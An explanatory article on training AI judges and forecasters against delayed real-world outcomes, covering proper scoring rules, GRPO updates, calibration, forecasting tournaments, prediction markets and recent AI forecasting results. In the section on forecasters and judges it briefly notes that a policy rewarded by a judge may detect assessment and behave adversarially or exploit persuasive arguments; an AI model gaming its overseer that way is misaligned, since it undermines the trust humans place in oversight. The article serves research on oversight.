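# Delayed real-world outcomes as ground truth for training AI judges

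## What an outcome label is and what the delay changes

An AI judge is a model that scores claims, plans or the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human checking is slow and expensive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge that is cheap to run oversees a second, often stronger model called the policy. Developers use the judge's scores to train the policy or to raise an alarm once the policy is in use.

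An AI judge can learn from human opinions, from answers that somebody already knows, or from what later happened in the world, such as whether a forecast came true, another laboratory got the same result, or a borrower repaid a loan. An outcome label is a later event that serves as the correct answer for an earlier score.

At time t the judge reads a case x and gives a verdict p, usually a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome y arrives at time t+d and is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The delay d can be a week for an inflation figure or years for a scientific paper's citations. Resolution means deciding, from evidence that appeared after t, whether y is 1 or 0.

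### Why designers want outcomes

The outcome label y is attractive because it does not depend on what a human rater or the judge itself believes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method for forecasting models on this independence. Elections end and courts rule regardless of what the model predicted, and anyone can look up the result afterwards. "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an essay by DeepMind researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton that The Decoder covered, argues more broadly that rewards should come from an agent's experience of its environment and not from human prejudgement.

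Other labels come sooner than outcomes. In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer at once, but few problems outside those fields have such a checker. Human raters can score almost anything within minutes, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that their labels are expensive, and Shah and colleagues suspect that raters favour long answers and answers that match their own views. A rater who scores advice on the spot is also guessing at its consequences, and *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback given in hindsight, argues that the AI can influence the guess. The cheapest option is to ask the judge again later, or to ask another model. But the second opinion is based on the same information as the first, so the bias that caused an error will probably remain. An outcome adds evidence that nobody had at time t.

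Even though the event may not depend on anyone's opinion, its label depends on how a person or model interprets the evidence. In *Future-as-Label*, a frozen language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns the labels using later news, without seeing the forecasts. The researchers discard any question it cannot settle with high confidence. Turtel and colleagues hold that its mistakes add noise without giving the trained model anything to exploit. That seems right for random mistakes, but if the labelling model regularly counted a lack of news coverage as a "no", it would push every model trained on its labels towards "no". Models may also do badly on unclear cases if those cases are discarded from their training.

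### Scoring a probability

An outcome y is either 0 or 1, but a verdict p can be a probability such as 0.7, so training needs a rule for scoring p against y. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest probability, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

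Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A verdict of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A verdict of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q and the verdict is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The q(1 − q) term comes from the randomness of the event, and no judge can remove it. The (p − q)² term comes from the gap between the verdict and the true chance. In this example, the confident judge does no better than one that always answers 50%, which also has an expected squared error of 0.25.

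The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, and higher scores (closer to zero) are better. On the same example, a verdict of 0.7 scores −0.61 on average, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The log score therefore ranks the overconfident verdict below a constant 50%, whereas the two tie under the Brier score. The two scoring rules differ more as verdicts approach 0 or 1, because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1 while the log penalty for a confident miss has no limit.

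In practice trainers cap that penalty, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, proves that the log score stops being proper once the trainer puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability of what happened. If the true chance of an event is 0.9995, the chance of the opposite result is already below the floor, so a forecaster that reports 1 instead gets the same penalty when it is wrong and a slightly better score when it is right. This hardly matters for football results, but it could matter a good deal for a judge that assesses the risk of rare disasters.

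Another problem can arise when a designer rewards a model for both a correct answer and an honest probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the Brier score works in this combination, because the expected total always rises with the chance of being right. But under the log score, with natural logarithms and one point for a correct answer, the expected total is negative until the chance of being right reaches about 65%. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, scores zero, so a model would do better to give that answer than one with a 60% chance of being right.

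A judge is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases with a verdict near 0.7 turn out 1. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the verdicts into ten bins, takes the gap between the average verdict and the actual frequency in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Shah and colleagues want a cheap judge to escalate difficult cases, which it can do only if its uncertainty is reliable. They note that training with a proper scoring rule also produces calibration, which judges built from general-purpose language models otherwise lack.

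Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, though. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes". A judge that gave 0.285 every time would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.204, but its verdicts wouldn't have distinguished one case from another. The best trained model had a better Brier score, 0.165, despite a calibration error of 0.057. The Brier score splits exactly into calibration plus refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same verdict. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends this split to every proper scoring rule.

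The same experiments compared five strictly proper rules as training rewards for one model. In theory, all five reward the same honest answer. The model trained with the log rule was better calibrated than the one trained with the Brier rule (a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.057), while their Brier scores were nearly equal. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and the small differences in overall accuracy varied when the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs, so this is weak evidence for preferring either rule.

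### Turning a verdict into a dated prediction

A verdict such as "this plan is sound" can't get an outcome label, because there is no date on which anyone can look up the answer. The designer has to restate it as a prediction with a date and a resolution rule. For example, if a judge assesses a hospital's proposal for shortening its waiting times, the prediction might be that the median wait in the emergency department will be under three hours in June, according to the hospital's published figures.

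The rule for resolving a question has to be detailed, because otherwise two careful readers of the same news could record different outcomes. One question in the scoring-rule experiments, with a prediction date of 3 December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The full rule, which Turtel and colleagues print, requires a written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments, excludes informal understandings and one-sided pauses, and accepts confirmation from official state sources or major news outlets. Another of their questions concerns a rupee–rouble payment system. An announcement counts only if the system is ready for use or in active deployment, so one that is still "under discussion" does not qualify.

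The outcome label captures less than the judge's verdict. It leaves out the reasons for both the outcome and the verdict. Waiting times may fall because the flu season ended early, and a judge that approved the plan on a bad argument gets the same score as one that understood it. The label also leaves out values, since the passage of time doesn't settle whether shorter waits were worth the money. If staff met the target by sending patients home too soon, y is still 1. The designer can add a question about readmissions, but such questions only cover harms that somebody thought of at time t.

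### Forecasters and judges

A forecaster predicts events, while a judge assesses someone else's claim. The judge's input x contains an argument, a plan or an answer, which may come from a policy whose reward is the judge's score. Training moves that policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, a problem that does not arise when a model forecasts an election. Shah and colleagues add that a policy may detect that it is being assessed and behave adversarially.

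*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a small experiment with a frozen model, "Alice", that solved problems, and a second model, "Bob", that the researchers trained under two reward schemes. The first rewarded Bob when its assessment of Alice's solution matched the solution's known correctness. The second rewarded Bob for convincing a separate language model of the correct verdict. Only the first scheme trains Bob as a judge in the strict sense, and its labels were available immediately. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which studies judges that hear two sides argue, proposes training an AI judge on known correct answers, on the probabilities that human judges gave, or on a mixture. An outcome label would belong to the first category, as a correct answer that becomes known only later.

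Much of the evidence on delayed outcomes concerns forecasters, and it shows that a model can learn from outcome labels. But a judge trained the same way could forecast well and still be swayed by arguments designed to persuade it.

### How a score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes high-reward outputs more likely. When designers train a judge on outcomes, the judge is the policy and the scoring rule determines the reward.

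A reward is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a Brier score of 0.09 may be excellent on a hard case and poor on an easy one. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and instead samples several outputs for the same question, using their average reward as the baseline. An output's advantage is how far its reward is above or below that average. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

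Here is one step of it for four sampled verdicts on one case. The reward is the negative Brier score, and the true chance is 0.7.

| Verdict p | Advantage if y = 1 | Advantage if y = 0 | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after dividing by the group's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
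| 0.9 | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

On average the honest verdict of 0.7 gains most, as it should under a proper scoring rule. The last column also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original form of GRPO does. Turtel and colleagues left that step out, arguing that it makes the size of the signal depend on which forecasts happen to be in the group. The division can also remove the benefit of a proper scoring rule. In this example, it shrinks the heavy penalty for a confident miss to about the size of the bonus for a confident hit, so the overconfident verdict gains most.

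GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that on tasks with right and wrong answers, the model learns nothing when every sample succeeds or every sample fails. Likewise, a judge learns nothing from four identical verdicts, even if they are all wrong.

### Luck, credit, drift and missing labels

If y turns out to be 1 in the example above, which happens seven times in ten, the verdict of 0.9 gets the largest boost. The worse judge therefore looks better in most individual cases. If every case had a true chance of 0.7, it would take about 84 independent outcomes before the honest judge's expected lead was twice its standard error. Common training methods make luck harder to see. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) observes that a lucky success and a confident success are reinforced equally when the update uses only what came after the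 action. Scoring the probability makes the reward depend on confidence, but it still depends on the luck in y as well.

Credit assignment is the problem of finding which verdict, or which step of reasoning, deserves credit for the result. A judge may write pages of reasoning before giving its number, and the basic form of GRPO gives every token in those pages the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound inference or an irrelevant aside. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that rewards each step separately, but it needs a model that can score the steps, and a result that arrives months later doesn't include those scores.

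Drift is whatever changes between t and t+d. Conditions change, developers replace the policy that the judge was assessing, and the label itself can change meaning, as when a hospital starts counting waiting times differently. Training on events that have already resolved, with later information hidden from the model, avoids the delay, but those past cases may still differ from future ones.

Some labels are also missing. An open case has no y yet, and counting it as 0 would train the judge to treat slow successes as failures. Other outcomes are never observed because of the judge's verdict. If a low score stops the hospital's plan, nobody learns how long the waits would have been.

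## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

The largest trial in which judges were scored only after the outcomes were known used human judges. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events. The tournament had nearly 500 questions over the four years, according to the blog Isegoria. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The participants made forecasts and did not assess anyone else's arguments.

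### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. It recruited volunteers online and ran randomised experiments on them during the competition. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers 199 questions from those two years. The first year began with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, many of them returning. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102.

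Participants could revise a forecast until its question closed, and the project averaged their Brier scores over both days and questions. Suppose someone says 30% for the first 60 days of a 100-day question and 90% for the last 40, and the event happens. Their average daily score is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.298, compared with 0.01 for someone who said 90% from the start. Daily scoring rewards people for being right early, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck much because all 100 daily scores depend on the same outcome.

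The experiments tested three ways of improving accuracy. A training module of about 45 minutes taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Other participants worked in teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the project also put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of "superforecasters".

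The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a 0-to-2 version of the score, so the figures here are half of theirs, to match the 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions.

| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
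| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained individuals were in its last. Teamwork helped more than training did, and in the second year training gave team members no advantage in the first or last week. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is always 80% confident, and so right 80% of the time, would score 0.16 on the halved scale. At 93% the score would be about 0.07, close to that of the best superforecasters.

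Of the three methods, only selection used outcome labels. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the accuracy of the first year's best forecasters held up two years in a row. If their first-year scores had come from luck, they would have drifted back towards the average in the second year. Late outcomes can therefore identify people with lasting skill. It is harder to tell how much of the superforecasters' lead came from skill they already had, because they also worked in elite teams and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

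It is less clear whether late outcomes taught anyone to forecast. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the participants, who had made more than 150,000 forecasts, and found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. They list delayed feedback among the conditions usually associated with poor performance. But all participants could see their own scores, so the study had no comparison group that practised without learning the outcomes.

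A sensible forecast can score badly on a single question. In one case, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly how often such events happen in four months, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a shard of glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the halved scale, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Training on this question alone would have favoured the untrained people's forecasts.

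### Accuracy over months and decades

Forecasts get worse the further away the event is, but how much worse depends on the forecaster. According to the Hindustan Times's summary of the 2015 superforecaster study, the best forecasters could distinguish, 300 days ahead, events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. This finding concerns discrimination, so it doesn't imply that the two groups' probabilities were equally well calibrated at those horizons.

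There is little evidence on forecasts that look more than a year or two ahead, because it depends on someone having asked precise questions decades ago. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last questions resolved in 2022.

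On nuclear weapons questions, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists, but they had no advantage on border questions (0.097 against 0.092). Each extra year of horizon added about 0.005 to the error on border questions and 0.002 on nuclear ones, or about 0.10 and 0.04 over the 20 years between the shortest and longest forecasts. So expertise seems to have helped most on the more predictable subject.

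Low scores are easy to get on rare events, so these scores are less impressive than they look beside those from the IARPA tournament. Someone who answered "no change" to every 25-year nuclear question would have scored about 0.12. The specialists' advantage also comes from only three changes of status, in India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the 1988 study had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists. The significance tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, even though one nuclear test can settle both the 10-year and the 25-year question.

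Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts under hypothetical outcomes. The specialists' advantage grew in a scenario where Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb by 2022 and disappeared in one where there had been a nuclear war. If one event can change the result of a 25-year comparison this much, a judge trained on such outcomes would be learning largely from chance.

Comparing a forecaster's probabilities over different time spans is one way to check long-range forecasts before the outcome is known. If the risk is constant and independent from year to year, an event with probability f in one period has probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ over T periods, so 10% in five years implies 41% in twenty-five. A forecaster who gives 10% for five years and 12% for twenty-five must expect the risk to fall steeply, and can be asked why. Forecasts that pass this check are consistent with each other but may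 still all be wrong.

### How prediction markets pay

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance would expect to profit by buying at 60 cents or selling at 80, so the price roughly reflects the group's estimate of the probability. As in a tournament, the payoff comes only after the outcome is known.

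An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller at the same moment, which is hard to arrange for obscure questions. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule lets a person trade alone. A sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current estimate with their own. After the question resolves, each trader receives the score of their estimate minus the score of the estimate it replaced. If the scoring rule is proper, a trader who reports only once can expect the highest score by giving the probability they believe.

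Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, give an example in which a company wants to know whether its software will come out in March or June. The market uses the log score and opens at 50% for each month. With one unit of score worth $100, it works like this:

| Step | Chance of March | Payment if March | Payment if June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50% → 40% | −$22.31 | +$18.23 |
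| Second trader | 40% → 70% | +$55.96 | −$69.31 |
| Sponsor's net cost | 50% → 70% | $33.65 | −$51.08 |

The middle estimate cancels out, so the sponsor pays only for the change from the first estimate to the last. If the last estimate is further from the truth than the first, the sponsor makes money. The most the sponsor can lose in this example is $100 × ln 2, about $69, however many people trade. A trader who repeats the current estimate earns nothing, which makes the rule attractive for paying several judges who work on the same case in turn.

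Traders may still have reasons to delay trading on what they know. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 2% chance and each trader holds an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. One favourable clue raises the probability to about 8%, a second to 25% and a third to 57%. The third report earns the most on average, so a trader who expects to be first would rather wait. When everyone has the same clue, traders have an incentive to rush, and they can waste money competing to be first by a few seconds.

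Ghoneim and Williamson cite earlier work in which markets beat polls and expert opinion. Polls are harder to beat when their members know they will be scored. During the IARPA tournament, Atanasov and colleagues (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to markets or to polls scored with the Brier rule. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good track records, and corrected the combined probabilities for miscalibration. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

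Questions that take years to resolve are awkward for markets because traders' money is locked up until then. Suppose an event has a true chance of 2% within ten years, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 10 cents. A trader can take the other side for 90 cents and expect 98 back, a gain of 9% in total and under 1% a year. If a savings account pays 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, the trader would do better with the savings account. On these assumptions, nobody has a financial reason to hold either side until resolution at any price between about 1.4 and 34 cents. Paying interest on the stakes would fix most of this, although traders would still have to trust the exchange to exist in ten years. Decision markets, whose prices help to choose an action, have another problem because questions about the rejected options never resolve.

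### How many questions separate skill from luck

A fair comparison of two forecasters scores them on the same questions and takes the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If they give probabilities p₁ and p₂ for an event whose true chance is q, the standard deviation of that difference is 2|p₁ − p₂|√(q(1 − q)). For example, if they disagree by 15 percentage points about an event with a 50% chance, the standard deviation is 0.15.

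If the gap between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and one forecaster is truly better by 0.01 on average, the standard error of the average gap after n independent questions is 0.15/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed average. If that average equals the true gap, the interval excludes zero once n exceeds (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 860 questions. But a comparison with 860 questions would miss the real gap about half the time, because the observed average will often fall below 0.01 by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 1,760 questions. At the Good Judgment Project's rate of 199 questions in two years, that would take nearly 18 years.

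A gap of 0.01 is small but matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) puts the full gap between always answering 50% and the professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus at 0.13. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) quotes a 2025 estimate that AI forecasters were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a lead of 0.01 is about seven months of progress, and a developer may replace the model long before enough questions resolve to confirm the lead.

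Large differences show up much faster, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap. The superforecasters' first-week lead over untrained individuals was about 0.10, which would take fewer than 20 questions to detect with the same spread. (Forecasters that far apart probably have a larger spread too, so the real number would be higher.)

More questions are needed when some of them are related. Ten questions about one war, for example, may all depend on the same ceasefire. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the sample has to be 2.2 times as large, or about 3,900 questions instead of 1,760. Asking a thousand more people the same questions doesn't help much, because the same chance events affect all their scores.

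### Disputed outcomes and questions that resolve soon

The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. Suppose one forecaster says 95%, another says 85%, and the event happens. The first gains 0.02 on the second. If the person resolving the question wrongly records a "no", the first instead loses 0.18 to the second, which cancels the gains from nine correctly resolved questions of the same kind. Such errors hurt the more confident forecaster more, and the more confident forecaster is often the better one.

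Tetlock and colleagues admit that some of their questions fail the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer a question without asking what it means. The phrase "officially declared nuclear power" needed explaining. Israel had nuclear weapons but had not admitted it, so the 1988 question about Israel was really about whether its policy would change. The border questions required recognition by at least one other state, but the scorers also counted changes made by force that lacked wide recognition. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has reviewed historical forecasts, adds that a government agency may stop publishing the figure on which a long-range question depends.

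Discarding disputed questions makes the scores cleaner but leaves an easier set. Selecting questions that resolve soon creates a similar bias. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this complaint about ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, whose resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the complaint applies to any young benchmark. Long questions can also bias the scores. "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve early only as a "yes", so counting only resolved questions favors forecasters who say yes too often.

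### Scoring forecasts against another group

Reciprocal scoring can be used when no outcome will arrive in time. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues (2021) pay forecasters for predicting the median answer of a second skilled group they cannot communicate with. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, their best guess at the group's answer is their own best guess at the truth. Surrogate scoring rules also score people against their peers, but statistically correct for the peers' errors.

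Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those from people paid according to the actual outcomes. This is evidence that the incentive works, at least on questions that resolve soon enough to check. They then used the method to estimate how many lives different Covid-19 policies would save, which nobody can observe directly. Separate groups of superforecasters gave similar estimates, but this is weaker evidence because groups with the same training and news sources would tend to agree even if they were wrong.

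Reciprocal scoring can reward shared error. Suppose a misleading report has persuaded the other group that an event has a 60% chance, and one forecaster has spotted the flaw and believes 20%. That forecaster receives a penalty of (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for answering honestly and no penalty for repeating the mistake. The problem would probably be worse with AI judges trained on much the same text. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, an essay about a long-range tournament, argues that such forecasts resemble opinion polls and hardly count as forecasts. That seems too strong for horizons of a few years, but the argument is hard to answer for questions that nobody will ever score.

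### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Earlier claims of parity mostly came from tests on past events, where it is hard to rule out that the systems had access to the outcomes, and Metaculus rejected those claims in a review in the spring of 2026. The newer results come from questions whose outcomes were not yet known when the systems made their forecasts.

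In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, which has several language models research a question and then combines their forecasts. Its p-value in the test of equal accuracy was 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values of 0.14 to 0.16. A high p-value shows only that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, and a small sample can also be compatible with large differences. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events. The other half of the benchmark consists of questions generated from data series such as share prices, and 17 entries were ahead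 of the superforecasters on these in preliminary results.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for people and models having answered different questions, and says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving models are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. The criticism is fair, and the institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions this autumn.

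Dominus (2026) raises a different problem with the market questions in *The copier line*. Forecasters receive the current market price along with each question, so they can copy it. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for multiple tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Without that correction, about 13 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market would look significantly better by luck at the usual 95% level. A forecaster that copied the price would have earned nothing under Hanson's rule but would have ranked near the top of this leaderboard.

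Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving bots and professionals the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers. In the tournament that began in January 2026, a team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals on 99 questions (95% interval for the difference: −4.87 to 2.37). The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, the professionals still looked stronger in the 2026 tournament, where nine of the ten earned more total points than any bot.

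On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July. A cup has about fifty questions, according to the same article. With the spread of 0.15 used above, that leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04 either way on the gap between two entrants, so the win alone is weak evidence of who is better. Three AIs in the top five is stronger evidence. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on his bot, which finished ahead of four well-funded startups. Either a bot's performance now depends mostly on the underlying language model, or luck still decides the order at the top.

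Nobody has comparable results for AI forecasts made years ahead, because competent AI forecasters are too new for their long-range predictions to have resolved. The cup covers four months. The Hindustan Times quotes Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, who thinks human judgement still has an advantage at longer range, but he has little evidence for this.

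## Language models trained on questions that have already resolved

The Good Judgment Project scored 199 questions in its first two years, far too few to train a language model. Developers get thousands at once by using past events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. For example, a model with a cutoff of June 2024 has no record of who won that November's US election. A developer can give it a question about the election with news from September, hold back everything published later, and immediately score its two-month forecast against the known result. Researchers call this backtesting when they use it to test a forecaster, and the same past events can be used for training.

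### Future-as-Label step by step

*Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, uses a simple version of the procedure. Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose platform generates this kind of training data. They froze an archive of English-language news at a date t and generated a yes-or-no question about something that later news would settle. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as the predictor. Given the question and the news up to t, it generated written reasoning and then a probability. It did this four times for each question.

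The frozen resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to record the question's outcome as yes or no. Each of the four forecasts then received the log score for that outcome, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999, and GRPO reinforced the forecasts that scored above the group's mean.

The training set had 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025. One pass through it takes 160 updates of 32 questions each. The test set had 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus and 500 that the researchers generated in the same way as the training set, all with prediction dates from February 2025 onwards.

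| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, no forecasting training | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

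These gains are large, but the starting point was poor. Before training, the model did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. A fairer baseline is to always forecast the rate at which questions resolve to "yes", which *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) puts at roughly 30% for Metaculus. If the 293 questions were typical, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B. The trained model beats its own starting point by 0.07 but this baseline by only about 0.03, so some of what it learned may simply be that most questions resolve to "no".

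The questions were about events days or several weeks ahead, so the experiment offers no evidence about outcomes that take years. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, and another language model assigned every label.

### One update worked out

Suppose the four forecasts for one question are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, their log scores are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a mean of −0.30. Subtracting the mean from each score gives the advantages in the second column. The third column shows the advantages if the event does not happen. The last column adds up the advantages over ten questions with these same four forecasts, where seven resolve to "yes" and three to "no".

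| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Total over 7 yes and 3 no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.29 |
| 0.7 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.23 |
| 0.9 | +0.19 | −0.79 | −1.03 |

After a "yes", the highest forecast gets the largest boost, and 0.99 would have got a larger one if the model had sampled it. After a "no", the lowest forecast gets the largest boost. A forecast of 0.7 is never the best for a single question, because once the answer is known the best forecast is always 0 or 1. Over the ten questions, though, 0.7 has the best total score. A forecast of 0.9 scores slightly better than 0.7 on seven of them but much worse on the other three.

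Each training question has only one outcome, so the averaging happens across different questions that the model reasons about in similar ways, such as ten bills that all had narrow majorities in committee. Repeating a question pushes the forecast closer to 0% or 100% each time, because the answer never changes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, report severe overfitting when a model went through its questions a second time, so they showed it each question once, in chronological order.

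### Dropping the division by the spread

In that earlier experiment, the team also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the negative Brier score as the reward. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the extreme forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero" and its forecast was 0.000.

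The division shrinks the penalty for a confident wrong forecast until it is not much larger than the bonus for a confident correct one, as in the earlier example with the Brier score. Applied to the log scores above, it would make 0.9 the forecast that gains the most over the ten questions.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested the division on made-up questions whose true probabilities they knew. They created 20 categories of question, gave each a random chance of "yes", and trained a tiny model to state that chance. With the division, the trained model answered 1% or 99% for every category, the lowest and highest values available. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. A language model that predicted the results of gene-editing experiments had a similar gap (0.292 against 0.036). Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a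 developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem. *AlphaBet* confirms the harm for forecasts of world events, under both the Brier and the log score, and proves that the division can also make forecasts too cautious when there are more than two possible answers.

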